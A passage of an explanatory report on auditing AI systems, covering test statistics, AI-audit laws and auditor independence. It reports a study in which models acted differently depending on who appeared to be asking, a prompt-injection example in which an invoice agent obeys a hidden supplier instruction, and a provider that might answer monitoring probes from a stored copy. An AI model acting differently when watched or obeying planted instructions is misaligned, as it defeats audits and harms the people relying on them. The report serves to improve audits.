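Suppose the tool fails 1% of the time and the tests are independent. The chance of 299 tests without a failure is 0.99^299, or about 5%. If the auditor sees 299 clean tests, either the failure rate is below 1% or something fairly unlikely has happened. More generally, solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean tests. A system with a higher rate would have had a more than 95% chance of failing at least once in those tests. So 299 clean tests support the claim "below 1%", and it takes 2,995 to support "below 0.1%".

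The first claim still allows for many failures. If an employer screens 100,000 applicants a year, 299 clean tests are consistent with nearly 1,000 failures a year. Most testers in Singapore's pilot ran only a few hundred cases, so even a perfect result could not have supported a much stronger claim.

### Why a perfect score is a poor pass mark

A rule that allows no failures will reject many systems that meet the limit. Suppose the limit is a 1% failure rate and a system's true rate is 0.5%. The system will get through 299 tests without a failure only 22% of the time (0.995^299). Two auditors who test it separately will disagree 35% of the time (2 × 0.223 × 0.777), even if neither makes a mistake.

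The zero-failure rule protects applicants from bad systems, but a good system can easily fail by chance. An auditor can reduce both the risk of passing a bad system and the risk of failing a good one by running more tests and allowing a few failures.

| Test | Chance of passing if the true failure rate is 1% | If it is 0.5% | If it is 0.1% | Two auditors disagree about the 0.5% system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
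| 299 trials, no failures allowed | 5% | 22% | 74% | 35% |
| 1,700 trials, up to 10 failures | 5% | 76% | Almost 100% | 36% |
| 3,000 trials, up to 20 failures | 3% | 92% | Almost 100% | 15% |

With 1,700 trials, the good system's chance of passing rises from 22% to 76%, but the auditors disagree about as often as before. Disagreement is most common when the chance of passing is near 50%, and both figures are about equally far from that. It takes 3,000 trials to make disagreement fairly rare.

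No sample size gives a reliable verdict for every system. A system that fails 0.7% of the time would pass the largest test in the table about 47% of the time, so chance would largely decide whether it was certified. The auditor should therefore publish the numbers along with the verdict. For example, 12 failures in 3,000 trials give an estimated failure rate of 0.4% and an upper bound of about 0.65%. A buyer with a stricter limit than the certifier's could then compare these figures with that limit.

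Audits also need a rule for retests. A system that fails 1% of the time has only a 5% chance of passing the first test in the table, but if a company could take the test 14 times and submit its best result, that chance would rise to 51% (1 − 0.95^14). Companies should have to register each attempt before it starts, because the 95% confidence level means very little if they can leave out failed attempts.

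### When 300 tests are worth only 44

These calculations assume that tests are independent, but real tests seldom are. If an auditor takes ten CVs and rewrites each one 30 ways, the 300 tests fall into ten groups, and the tests in each group share the quirks of one CV.

Statisticians correct for this with a formula called the design effect. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply it to panels of AI auditors that tend to miss the same faults. It also works for prompts. If the tests come in groups of m and have a correlation of ρ within each group, then N tests give about as much information as N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones.

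Kelly and colleagues found correlations of 0.09 to 0.20 within their families of questions for the 12 best models. At a correlation of 0.20, 300 tests in families of four give as much information as about 188 independent tests. The 300 tests from ten CVs give only as much as about 44, so if none of them failed, the auditor could conclude only that the failure rate is below 7%.

Repeating the same question can add even less. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of questions correctly on single tries in Humanity's First Exam. If each try had failed independently, it would have given 16 correct answers in a row only 70% of the time (0.978^16). The actual figure was 92.4%, because a few questions accounted for most of its failures. Repeats show whether a model answers a particular question consistently, but an auditor who wants to know the overall failure rate should usually spend the money on new questions.

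Rare groups cause a similar problem. If 1% of applicants are blind and the auditor picks 3,000 applications at random, about 30 will come from blind applicants. Finding no failures among those 30 would support only the claim that the group's failure rate is below 10%, even if the overall result looked good. The auditor can fix this by testing extra applications from the group and giving them less weight in the overall rate.

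The test data may also differ from the data the tool will process in use. UK AISI found that people's questions about whether they were talking to an AI were much more diverse than machine-generated ones, and that only 31% of people asked directly in ambiguous situations. An auditor who tests a tool on 3,000 tidy CVs written by a language model will learn only how it handles tidy CVs. Real past applications are better, but they may not resemble those the employer receives after opening an office in another country.

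Marking the answers introduces its own errors. Kelly and colleagues used an AI model to mark theirs, and a second model flagged about 0.3% of all the answers as arguably correct but marked wrong. At that rate, a flawless system would pass a zero-failure test of 299 trials only about 41% of the time (0.997^299). A person should check every apparent failure before it counts, and also a sample of the apparent successes, since the company has no reason to challenge those.

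### Who seems to be asking

A test can also mislead if the system treats auditors differently from other users. Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, reported evidence of this in August 2026. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models the same tasks while varying the user's name, email address and job. They used 280 identities: 70 well-known people in AI, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 ordinary Americans.

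The average effects were small. When the user seemed to be a well-known AI figure rather than an ordinary user, Claude's stated confidence that it would act as it had said in an ethical dilemma was 1.4 percentage points lower. It also estimated its chance of solving a hard problem as 1.5 percentage points lower, and graded answers 0.11 points lower out of ten. It refused borderline requests about equally often for both groups.

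Some individuals had a much larger effect. When the user seemed to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's stated confidence fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. It was 14 points more likely to treat them as suspicious when the user seemed to be the linguist Emily Bender. Zhong and colleagues then compared 24 models from six families. Of these, 22 stated lower confidence when the user seemed to be Askell, and the drop was statistically significant for 16.

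None of these tasks involved scoring CVs. A shift of one or two points wouldn't explain an impact ratio of 0.75, but it could matter a great deal to a test with a 1% limit. The invented employees of AI organisations also shifted results in the same direction as the famous names, though by less, so an auditor's email address might be enough to affect a result. Auditors could reduce this risk by testing through ordinary customer accounts, and could measure it by running some tests both as auditors and as ordinary customers.

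Reading the model's reasoning probably won't reveal the problem. Zhong and colleagues found mentions of who the user was in 64% of the reasoning they examined from GLM-4.6, an older model. They found such mentions in less than 3% of the reasoning from the latest GPT and Claude models, although those models' behaviour still changed.

Chiodo told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that sampling real conversations doesn't help anyone anticipate new problems. Both seem right about different tasks. Samples of real use are the best evidence of how often known failures happen, but auditors have to invent tests to look for failures that haven't happened yet.

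### What the law asks for

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't specify that level. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, the instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. The European Commission's *Article 9*, on risk management, also requires the provider to test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose.

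The words "probabilistic thresholds" suggest that the law expects providers to set a tolerable failure rate rather than achieve perfection. "Prior defined" should also stop a provider from choosing the threshold after seeing the results. But neither article sets a sample size or a level of confidence. One maker of CV tools could declare 95% accuracy after 100 tests and another after 10,000. The first tool's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%, while the second's would be within about half a point of 95%. A buyer who saw only the declared accuracy couldn't tell which estimate was more precise.

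The law couldn't sensibly set one number for every industry, but *Article 15* of the Act directs the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Until those benchmarks exist, standards could at least require every provider to state its failure rate in the same form, with the number of tests, the upper bound and a description of the test data.

An auditor could check all of that with yes-or-no questions, so binary criteria can work for a system whose outputs vary. A criterion might say, "In 3,000 tests on a random sample of last year's applications, changing the applicant's name shall move the score by more than five points in at most 20 of them." That is better than "The tool shall be consistent," but someone still has to justify the five points and the 20 failures. If the company chooses them, the criterion has the same weakness as an impact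 ratio that the employer's ethics committee picks.

The criterion also has to specify the model's settings. Many models can spend more or less effort on reasoning before they answer. Kelly and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Carbon got 80.5% of whole families right at high effort but only 63.1% at low effort. A company could pass its audit at high effort and then sell the product at low effort to save money. The criterion should also specify how to count refusals. Kelly and colleagues counted them as failures, which reduced Claude Opus 5.5's score on whole families from 67.4% to 63.0%. For the CV tool, a refusal to score an applicant should probably count as a failure, because the applicant may lose the chance of an interview.

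### Fixed versions and logs

The simplest way to stop a system from changing is to keep using the same version. Many providers offer endpoints that are supposed to serve one fixed version of a model, and an auditor can name that version in the target of evaluation.

This works only while the provider keeps the version available. Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and sent its requests to a newer model before Kelly and colleagues began their final tests, so they had to leave it out. The redirected Mistral model is more worrying, because a customer who missed the changelog could have kept using the old name without realizing the model had changed. Even a fixed model can behave differently if the employer changes its instructions or the program that extracts text from CVs, so the auditor needs to record those versions too.

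A company can also make the outputs repeatable. Engineers at Thinking Machines Lab made the server add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman became identical. In a separate speed test, their method increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a later version of the method.

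That tradeoff seems reasonable for a hiring tool, because a rejected applicant who appeals could then ask the employer to run the same CV again, and the score would be the same. But a tool can give repeatable outputs that are wrong and unfair, for example if it always loses half of any CV laid out in two columns. The model may also still be sensitive to small changes in wording.

Logs are a cheaper safeguard, but the employer should record each output along with the input, version and settings, because it may not be able to recreate the output later. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) examines how a model's outputs can change with the precision of the computer's arithmetic, even without random sampling. It offers a fix that reduces these differences but doesn't guarantee identical outputs.

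A genuine log can also be misleading if it is incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that recorded the contents of 3,413 public web addresses and had to exclude 82 because the records might have been incomplete. Nobody had tampered with them, but in 74 cases the recording had stopped exactly at the software's size limit. Ghanem and Al-Bander want every important record to state what it covers, what it leaves out and whether the recording finished. For the CV tool, this would help an auditor notice if, say, the log was missing every application that had crashed the text extractor.

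### Monitoring between audits

Monitoring a model for changes is cheap. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) send an endpoint the single letter "x" every hour and record the probabilities of the first token in the reply. These vary a little even when nothing has changed, so the researchers use a statistical test to detect a shift in the average. At the prices OpenAI charged for GPT-4.1, this would cost about 14 cents a year. The method could detect a change as small as one extra training step.

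Only 23% of the working endpoints they tried on one large marketplace disclosed these probabilities. The 2026 method needs only the text of the reply. Chauvin and colleagues look for inputs for which the two most likely tokens have almost equal probability, because a tiny change in the model will then often change which one is more likely. Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents per endpoint per year.

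Neither method can determine whether a change is good or bad. An alarm might mean that the provider had replaced a chip or the whole model. A dishonest provider could also try to recognise the monitoring requests and answer them from a stored copy, though this would risk its reputation. The alarm is therefore best used to trigger a proper retest on CVs.

Brundage and colleagues propose a similar approach for frontier AI, with periodic deep reviews of slow-changing areas such as governance and safety culture, extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest.

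Frequent retests raise the chance that a compliant system will fail at least one. Suppose the CV tool's true failure rate stays at 0.5% all year, well within the limit, and the auditor repeats the 3,000-trial test every month. The tool has a 92% chance of passing each test but only a 36% chance of passing all twelve (0.9175^12). An auditor who suspended the certificate after any failed test would probably suspend this compliant tool at some point in the year.

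One solution is to run a second test straight after a failed one, with new CVs, and act only if the tool fails both. The same tool would then get through the year without action 92% of the time. However, a tool with a 1% failure rate would pass about 7% of the time each month, up from about 3%. That seems worthwhile, as long as the auditor commits to the retest rule before the first test and the company can't ask for a third.

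### Can a 12-month certificate cover a system that changes every month?

Suppose the maker of the CV tool releases an update on the first of every month. The auditor tests January's version and issues a certificate valid for a year. By December the maker has updated the tool 11 times, and the certificate is based on tests of a version that no employer is using.

Even if the maker stops updating the tool, this problem can remain because the underlying model may change. At the average rate Chauvin and colleagues found in 2025, an endpoint would have about a 58% chance of changing at least once in 12 months (1 − e^−0.86). The risk varies a lot by provider, so a company could greatly reduce it by choosing its provider carefully.

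Small updates can add up to a large change before an annual certificate expires. Schemes such as ForHumanity's already require a new certificate after a significant change, but each update may be too small to count as one. Suppose the January version of a tool recommends 36% of women and 40% of men, an impact ratio of 0.9, and each of the 11 monthly updates lowers the rate for women by half a percentage point while the rate for men stays the same. By December the tool recommends 30.5% of women, and the ratio is 0.76, below the four-fifths rule's threshold. The maker should therefore compare each new version with the one the auditor tested, not only with the previous month's.

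A 12-month certificate can reasonably cover how the maker manages the tool: who approves an update, what tests it must pass first and how the maker handles complaints. These procedures change slowly, and an auditor can check a year's records at once. The certificate can reasonably cover how the tool behaves only if something connects the current version to the one the auditor tested.

A retest could provide that connection. The certificate would name the version tested, and the finding about its behaviour would lapse with the next update unless the new version passed a test the auditor fixed in advance. To save money, the maker could run the test, with the auditor choosing the CVs and repeating a sample of the results. Anyone who looked up the certificate should be able to see the date of the last test and the version tested.

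Some changes would still require a full audit. The contract should list them, because "material" is too vague for a company and its auditor to agree on when money is at stake. The list might include a different underlying model, a new use such as deciding promotions, a move into a country with different applicants, and two failed retests in a row. If the maker skipped the audit, the certifier could use its ordinary powers to suspend or withdraw the certificate.

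This arrangement would suit the CV tool, because a computer can run 3,000 CVs overnight and compare the scores automatically. It would be much harder to use for an AI agent that negotiates contracts or treats patients' messages as instructions. To support a failure rate below 0.1%, someone would have to check at least 2,995 results for every monthly update, which would take about 500 hours at ten minutes each. The maker of such an agent would have to update it less often, find a reliable way to automate the checking, or settle for a weaker claim.

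## Who certifies the auditors and what independence they must show

An auditor who plans 3,000 tests of a CV tool needs to know some statistics and be willing to fail a paying client. A buyer who reads the certificate can't easily check either, so someone else has to, by certifying individual auditors, accrediting the firms that employ them, or keeping a state register. California has chosen a register, with a separate status for auditors it considers expert.

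| Route | What someone checks before the first audit | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate for an individual | Knowledge, through courses and an exam | Whether the auditor's employer allows enough time for a good audit |
| Accreditation of a firm | The firm's procedures, staff and impartiality, partly by watching its auditors work | Whether the accreditation body's own reviewers understand AI well enough |
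| Registration in California | Very little, since the auditor mainly supplies information about itself | Whether the auditor is any good |
| Designation in California as an IVO | Expertise, methods and conflicts of interest | How strict the criteria will be, since the state has until 2028 to write them |

### Certificates for individuals

ForHumanity trains individual auditors through its own online school, ForHumanity University. Candidates take courses on the audit process and the criteria, must score at least 70% on the quizzes, and then sit a proctored exam. They must also follow a code of ethics and professional conduct. Under ForHumanity's scheme, certification bodies employ these auditors, so any auditor a client works with should have passed the exam.

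An exam can show that someone knows the difference between SHALL and SHOULD, but it is weaker evidence that they would notice a doctored log or tell a client's chief executive about it.

ForHumanity's main rival in certifying auditors is probably ISACA, a professional association for people who audit IT systems. ISACA's Advanced in AI Audit certificate adds AI to the skills of people who already hold an auditing qualification, while ForHumanity teaches its own criteria. BABL AI also trains auditors. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, certifies people in AI governance, but those people are more likely to run a company's AI programme than to audit it. Current numbers of holders are hard to find for any of these certificates, so it's difficult to tell whether there are enough to staff even a modest programme of compulsory audits.

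Certifying individual auditors also doesn't prevent bad practices by their employers. If a firm sells a two-day audit of a system that needs two months, its staff will audit it poorly however well they did in the exam. This is the main reason to check firms as well, as accreditation bodies do under ISO/IEC 42006.

### California's register

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. One, AB 1405, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a public register by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

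A covered audit is one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems an organisation needs to comply with state law. An audit of a CV tool under New York City's Local Law 144 would fall outside this definition, and an ISO/IEC 42001 audit that a company buys only to reassure its customers probably would too. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* overstates the law's scope by describing it as a ban on unregistered people conducting any AI audit.

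To register, an auditor has to provide:

- its contact details and a description of its services in no more than 500 words
- the California laws under which it conducts covered audits
- any relevant certifications or accreditations it holds
- its standard procedure, including the standards it applies and the basis for any claims about its accuracy

AB 1405 does not require auditors to pass an exam or have a minimum amount of experience. The people on each audit must collectively have the necessary expertise, but nobody has to check this before the audit starts. The agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement. However, auditors must display their registration number on all their advertising, so customers will probably see the number more often than the disclaimer.

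The rules on what goes into an audit report are better. The auditor must describe anything in scope that it didn't assess and any important gaps in the evidence or access. A reader could therefore learn that the auditor of a CV tool never saw the override logs. But the auditor gives this report to the auditee, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it.

Where appropriate, the report must also describe measures that would reasonably fix each deficiency. ISO/IEC 42006 forbids certifiers to recommend specific remedies, because an auditor who suggests a fix one year will be judging its own suggestion the next. California bans auditors from evaluating anything they "materially designed", but it isn't clear whether a recommendation in a report would count. Including fixes in the report gives the company more useful advice but makes the auditor somewhat less independent.

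AB 1405 treats licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards as meeting its independence rules and most of its rules on reports. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it refers the matter to the California Board of Accountancy for investigation. This arrangement means accountants don't have to follow two sets of rules, and their profession's independence rules are older and more detailed than the bill's. But an accounting licence is not evidence that someone can test a language model, so the profession's general duty of competence will have to cover that.

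### Designation as an IVO

The other law, SB 813, creates a designation called independent verification organization (IVO). The agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish application requirements, criteria, and procedures for suspending or ending a designation. Applicants will have to submit their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. There is no deadline for designating the first IVO.

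An independent verification organization (IVO) may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but not on terms that make the payment or its amount depend on the result. It must be free of the company's control and can't depend on the company for its operations or management. After designation, it must report every year on its methods and on any funding changes that affect its independence. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must explain what kind of information it removed and why.

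SB 813 does not require anyone to hire an IVO or have an audit. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. The law takes effect on 1 January, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from Senator McNerney's office.

The agency has to consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Including competitors is a sensible precaution because they are less likely to agree on a rule that favours one of them, though they might still agree on rules that are easy for all of them to meet.

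From 2029, an IVO that conducts covered audits will also have to register under AB 1405. Customers could easily confuse this registration with designation as an IVO. An auditor can register by sending in a form, but "registered with the State of California" may sound as impressive as "designated by the State of California".

### Illinois, Virginia and Britain

SB 813 sets up a system for approving auditors without requiring anyone to use them. Illinois started from the other end. Its SB 315 requires frontier AI developers to have an independent audit every year, and sets rules on access for the auditors and on keeping and publishing the results, according to Transparency Coalition. (The group offered input on the Illinois bill and testified at hearings on the California ones, so it isn't a neutral observer.)

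Finding auditors is the obvious problem. METR, Apollo and others already examine frontier models, but they are small, and there is no accepted way to show that a new competitor is as good. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) overstates the problem a bit by objecting that the Illinois law describes a profession that does not exist.

Supporters of the Illinois law could reply that professions often grow after a law creates demand for them. Few people will spend years training to audit frontier models if nobody has to buy the audits. But weak auditors might take the work in the first few years and set low expectations for everyone else.

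Virginia's HB 797 directs a state commission on technology and science to conduct a study and recommend legislation for licensing AI auditors. Legislators could consider a bill in early 2027. A licence would presumably be harder to get than California's registration, because the state would have to find an auditor competent before the auditor could start work.

Britain is moving more slowly towards making AI auditing a profession. In 2025 the government planned to begin with a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills auditors need, and to consider certifying or registering individuals later. In September 2026 it published a toolkit for managing the risks of AI in the public sector. The toolkit recommends testing by people independent of the project team but, as Ghanem and Al-Bander point out, does not specify how independent they should be, so a colleague from the same organisation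 might qualify.

### The White House Accord

The US federal government has relied on promises from companies. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight for frontier models. The company runs internal controls, and an internal team checks that they work. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls. An independent committee of the board receives reports from both sets of auditors and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

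The accord originally had no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By the same day, it should have an internal safety team and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due on 31 January 2027, and each company also aims to convene its board committee by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

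The companies will hire auditors about a month before they have to settle the standards. An auditor can use that month, January, to learn how the company works. But with the deadline four weeks away, the company will be tempted to ask its auditor for help with the standards, and an auditor that agrees will later be checking its own work.

Each company also sets its own standards, so it could choose easy ones and pass. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards and best practices, which might reduce this problem if the meetings produce something specific.

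Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no enforcement mechanism for the agreement, which President Trump described as "morally binding". Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside evaluators, so they could perhaps claim to have met the December deadline without hiring anyone new.

Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomes the accord but criticises it for not defining who may conduct the assessments, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope that leaves out the biggest risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before an audit begins, and an independent review of each auditor's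 quality.

The article discloses that Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits. Stricter requirements would help Schellman against cheaper competitors, and other auditors have the same interest. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary on the accord by a working auditor, argues that a credible market keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both are still right about the gap, because if the accord doesn't define independence, a company can choose the definition that suits it.

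### Money, advice and jobs

The existing rules all prohibit an auditor's fee from depending on its findings, but they differ more on what other work the auditor may do for the client.

ForHumanity's ban on auditing and advising the same client lasts 12 months. Its rule against repeated referrals stops two firms from following the ban while depending on each other for business.

AB 1405 is stricter than ForHumanity in one way and looser in another. Its ban on auditors evaluating their own work has no time limit, so a firm that designed a company's bias controls six years ago still can't audit them. But the ban doesn't cover other work the auditor does for the same client. Suppose a consultancy earns $2 million a year from improving an employer's cybersecurity and $100,000 from auditing its CV tool. AB 1405's ban wouldn't apply, because the consultancy isn't evaluating its own work, but ForHumanity's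 would if the cybersecurity work counts as advice. A court or the agency would have to decide whether the arrangement breaks California's more general rule against interests that "would reasonably be expected to impair" independence.

In an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum asks that evaluators embedded in frontier AI companies have no other significant commercial business with them, and that the companies not own or govern the evaluators. It also asks for protection against retaliation, including lawsuits, and for funding that continues when the findings are unflattering. These last two conditions matter because a company can punish an auditor without breaking a rule about fees. Even an auditor whose fee is guaranteed this year has a good reason to keep the client happy, because the client can hire someone else next year.

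One solution is to pay auditors from a common fund. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into one, because philanthropic support is unpredictable and too small. It suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, start the fund. This would weaken the financial link between a company and its auditor, as an experiment on auditor pay in Gujarat also did. But the companies would still be paying as a group, so someone outside the group should choose the auditors.

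AB 1405 sets a cooling-off period for people who move from an auditee to an auditor. An auditor may not assign someone to an audit if, in the previous 12 months, that person worked for the auditee and had a material role in whatever the audit covers. People working on an audit also can't seek or accept a job with the auditee during that time.

Auditors face no cooling-off period before taking a job at a frontier lab they have audited. An earlier version of the bill would have banned such moves for 12 months after an audit, but legislators dropped the ban. By contrast, US law on financial audits bars a firm from auditing a public company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for that firm during the previous year.

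The missing rule seems like a mistake for frontier AI, where companies pay their staff far more than auditors do. Even without negotiating for a job during the audit, an auditor who hopes for an offer knows that a harsh report won't help. But a 12-month ban would make auditing less attractive to people who might want to work at a lab later, and good candidates are already scarce. A ban limited to the people who lead an audit or sign its conclusions might be a reasonable compromise.

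### Independent of the company, but not of its model

These rules all concern people and money, so they would not stop an auditor from using an auditee's AI model to check that auditee's AI.

Ghanem and Al-Bander proposed in September 2026 that auditors of AI agents grade their independence on three scales instead of declaring themselves independent. The overall grade would be the lowest of the three.

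| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What AI the auditor shares with the auditee | Who could secretly alter the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | The same model, instructions, safeguards and tools | The system itself, because the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | A different version of the model, with some shared tools, safeguards or hosting | The operator or the AI provider, because they control the logs |
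| 2 | An outside firm that the auditee pays | A different model from a different vendor, with at most the same cloud service | The provider, if it invents a record before anyone signs it |
| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI components, and a separate route to the data | Only someone who can defeat the secure hardware that produced the record |

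In the main example, an AI agent compares invoices with orders and flags any that don't match. A supplier hides an instruction in a note telling the agent not to flag a mismatch, and the agent follows it. If the auditor checks the same documents with the same model, that model will tend to follow the instruction too, and the auditor will then report that the invoice was fine.

The same thing could happen with an agent that reads CVs and rejects applicants without asking a recruiter, since an applicant might hide such an instruction in white text. An audit firm with no financial ties to the employer, appointed and paid by the employer's insurer, would get a 3 on the first scale. If the firm used the employer's model to repeat the ranking, it would get a 0 on the second scale and therefore a 0 overall.

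Ghanem and Al-Bander estimate how much this matters with a simple calculation. They assume that the auditee's system misses 10% of faults, and that 90% of those misses come from weaknesses that any auditor using the same model would share. Of every 100 faults the system misses, such an auditor would also miss 90 and catch nearly all of the other ten. An outside firm with a 90% chance of reporting what it catches would report about nine of the 100.

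They compare this firm with an in-house team that uses several vendors' models and a fixed program that checks the matching rules. The team catches about 86 of the 100 hardest faults. Even if it has only a 60% chance of reporting each one to anyone who matters, it reports about 52. The outside firm does better when someone has rewritten a log afterwards, at 90% against 60%. Signed records expose the change whatever model the auditor uses, but the outside firm is more likely to report it.

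Ghanem and Al-Bander chose these inputs rather than measuring them, and state that the ranking of some arrangements and the size of the gaps depend on them. The 90% figure for shared weaknesses is especially important. If the two copies of the model shared only half their misses, the outside firm would reveal about 43 of the 100 faults instead of nine, and the in-house team's advantage would be fairly small. Even at 90%, the outside firm would reveal more than the in-house team if that team reported less than about a tenth of what it found. Reporting that low may be plausible in a company that punishes bad news.

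Some evidence suggests that different models share weaknesses. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families gave about as much information as two independent judges. Those judges were rating text, so the result may not carry over to auditing. But it suggests that buying a model from another vendor helps less than one might expect, and adding more models of the same kind helps very little.

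Using the lowest of the three grades as the overall grade stops an auditor from hiding a serious weakness behind two good scores, which is the main argument for it. But it can also rule out an auditor that finds more faults. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest a minimum of 2 on every scale for high-risk systems, and in their model an auditor with those grades finds about 46 of the 100 hardest faults. The in-house team finds more but would fail the minimum because it gets a 1 on the first scale. Auditors should therefore publish all three grades, as Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend.

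The first scale's score of 3 for notified bodies also seems too high. Under the EU's AI Act, the company normally chooses its notified body and pays the fees, which looks more like a 2.

The second scale could be awkward to apply. An auditor of Anthropic that wanted to use a different vendor's model might have to send Anthropic's secrets to OpenAI or Google. It could avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own computers, or by having a person repeat the most important checks. Ghanem and Al-Bander give a person's check the top grade on this scale, since people don't share software with the system. For the CV agent, someone could read 50 rejected applications and compare their own decisions with the agent's. They think a conventional audit of the model is enough for a tool that only scores CVs for a recruiter.

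Asking auditors which models they use would take almost no effort, but neither of California's laws explicitly requires it. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that Local Law 144 and ISO/IEC 42006 cover only the first scale.

### Who will do the work?

Desai argues that frontier audits need technical evaluators, who know how models behave, and assurance professionals, who know how to test a company's controls. Few people are both, so mixed teams are the obvious answer, and some are forming. The American accountants' institute and AIUC, a company that insures and certifies AI agents, have announced a service that combines an established type of security audit with quarterly technical tests of agents.

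Strict independence rules make the shortage worse, since many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that make them. California's 12-month rule is fairly mild. An engineer who has just left OpenAI couldn't audit their former project, but could start auditing Anthropic immediately. That engineer might still own OpenAI shares, which would give them a reason to be hard on Anthropic. AB 1405's general rule on financial interests may cover this, but legislators probably didn't have this case in mind.

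Desai also worries that smaller developers won't be able to afford audits designed for the largest companies. If only a few auditors qualify, they can charge a lot, and the frontier companies will outbid everyone else for their time.

### Who pays when an audit is wrong?

If an auditor passes a CV-screening tool after a careless audit and the tool then rejects thousands of qualified women, AB 1405 lets the agency remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the state's attorney general. It doesn't specify compensation for the applicants or require the auditor to carry insurance.

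The applicants could try to sue the auditor, but accounting precedent isn't encouraging. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), California's supreme court held that an auditor is generally liable for ordinary negligence only to its client. Outsiders have a better chance if the auditor intended them to rely on a false statement in its report, but a rejected applicant who never saw the report would struggle to show that. ForHumanity wants auditors to be liable for false certificates, but as a charity it can't give outsiders a right to sue through its rules.

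It isn't obvious that the law should make auditors liable for everything. If one mistake about a frontier model could cost billions, sensible firms would either refuse the job or charge very high fees and write a report full of exceptions. Developers' own liability is also uncertain. Duball reports that Anthropic warns investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". An insurer that can't estimate what a developer might owe will find it even harder to price cover for the auditor. Capping damages except in cases of fraud might work, but neither California law includes such a cap.

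### Who checks the checkers?

Accreditation bodies check certifiers and one another, but this oversight works only if someone in the chain examines actual audits, not just the procedures for doing them.

California's agency has weaker powers. AB 1405 lets it investigate an auditor after receiving a report of misconduct, but doesn't set up routine inspections like the ones financial auditors face. A lenient audit would probably go unreported, because the auditee is happy with the result and the rejected applicant has no right to read the report. The auditor's own employees are the most likely to know that an audit was lenient.

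Under AB 1405, an auditor may not stop its employees from reporting violations to the agency, the attorney general or the labour commissioner, or punish them for doing so. This may be one of the law's most useful provisions, but it works only if an employee is willing to accuse their own employer.

Random inspections would depend less on someone having the courage to complain. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for ten years, so the agency could ask for the files of, say, one covered audit in 20 each year and have a second team repeat the main checks. It can adopt regulations that are "reasonably necessary" to carry out the law, though an auditor might argue that this power doesn't cover inspections without a complaint. The agency would also need staff who can tell a good audit from a bad one, and would have to hire them from the same small pool as the auditors and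 the AI companies.

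## What happened where audits were required

California's and Illinois's audit laws are too new to have produced results. New York City has required audits of hiring tools since 2023, and the EU now requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms. Researchers have studied what companies published under both laws, but the best evidence on whether audits change conduct comes from a randomised trial that economists ran at factories in Gujarat, India.

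### What New York City requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from screening applicants or candidates for promotion with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice before using the tool. Those applicants may ask for a different selection process. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 2023.

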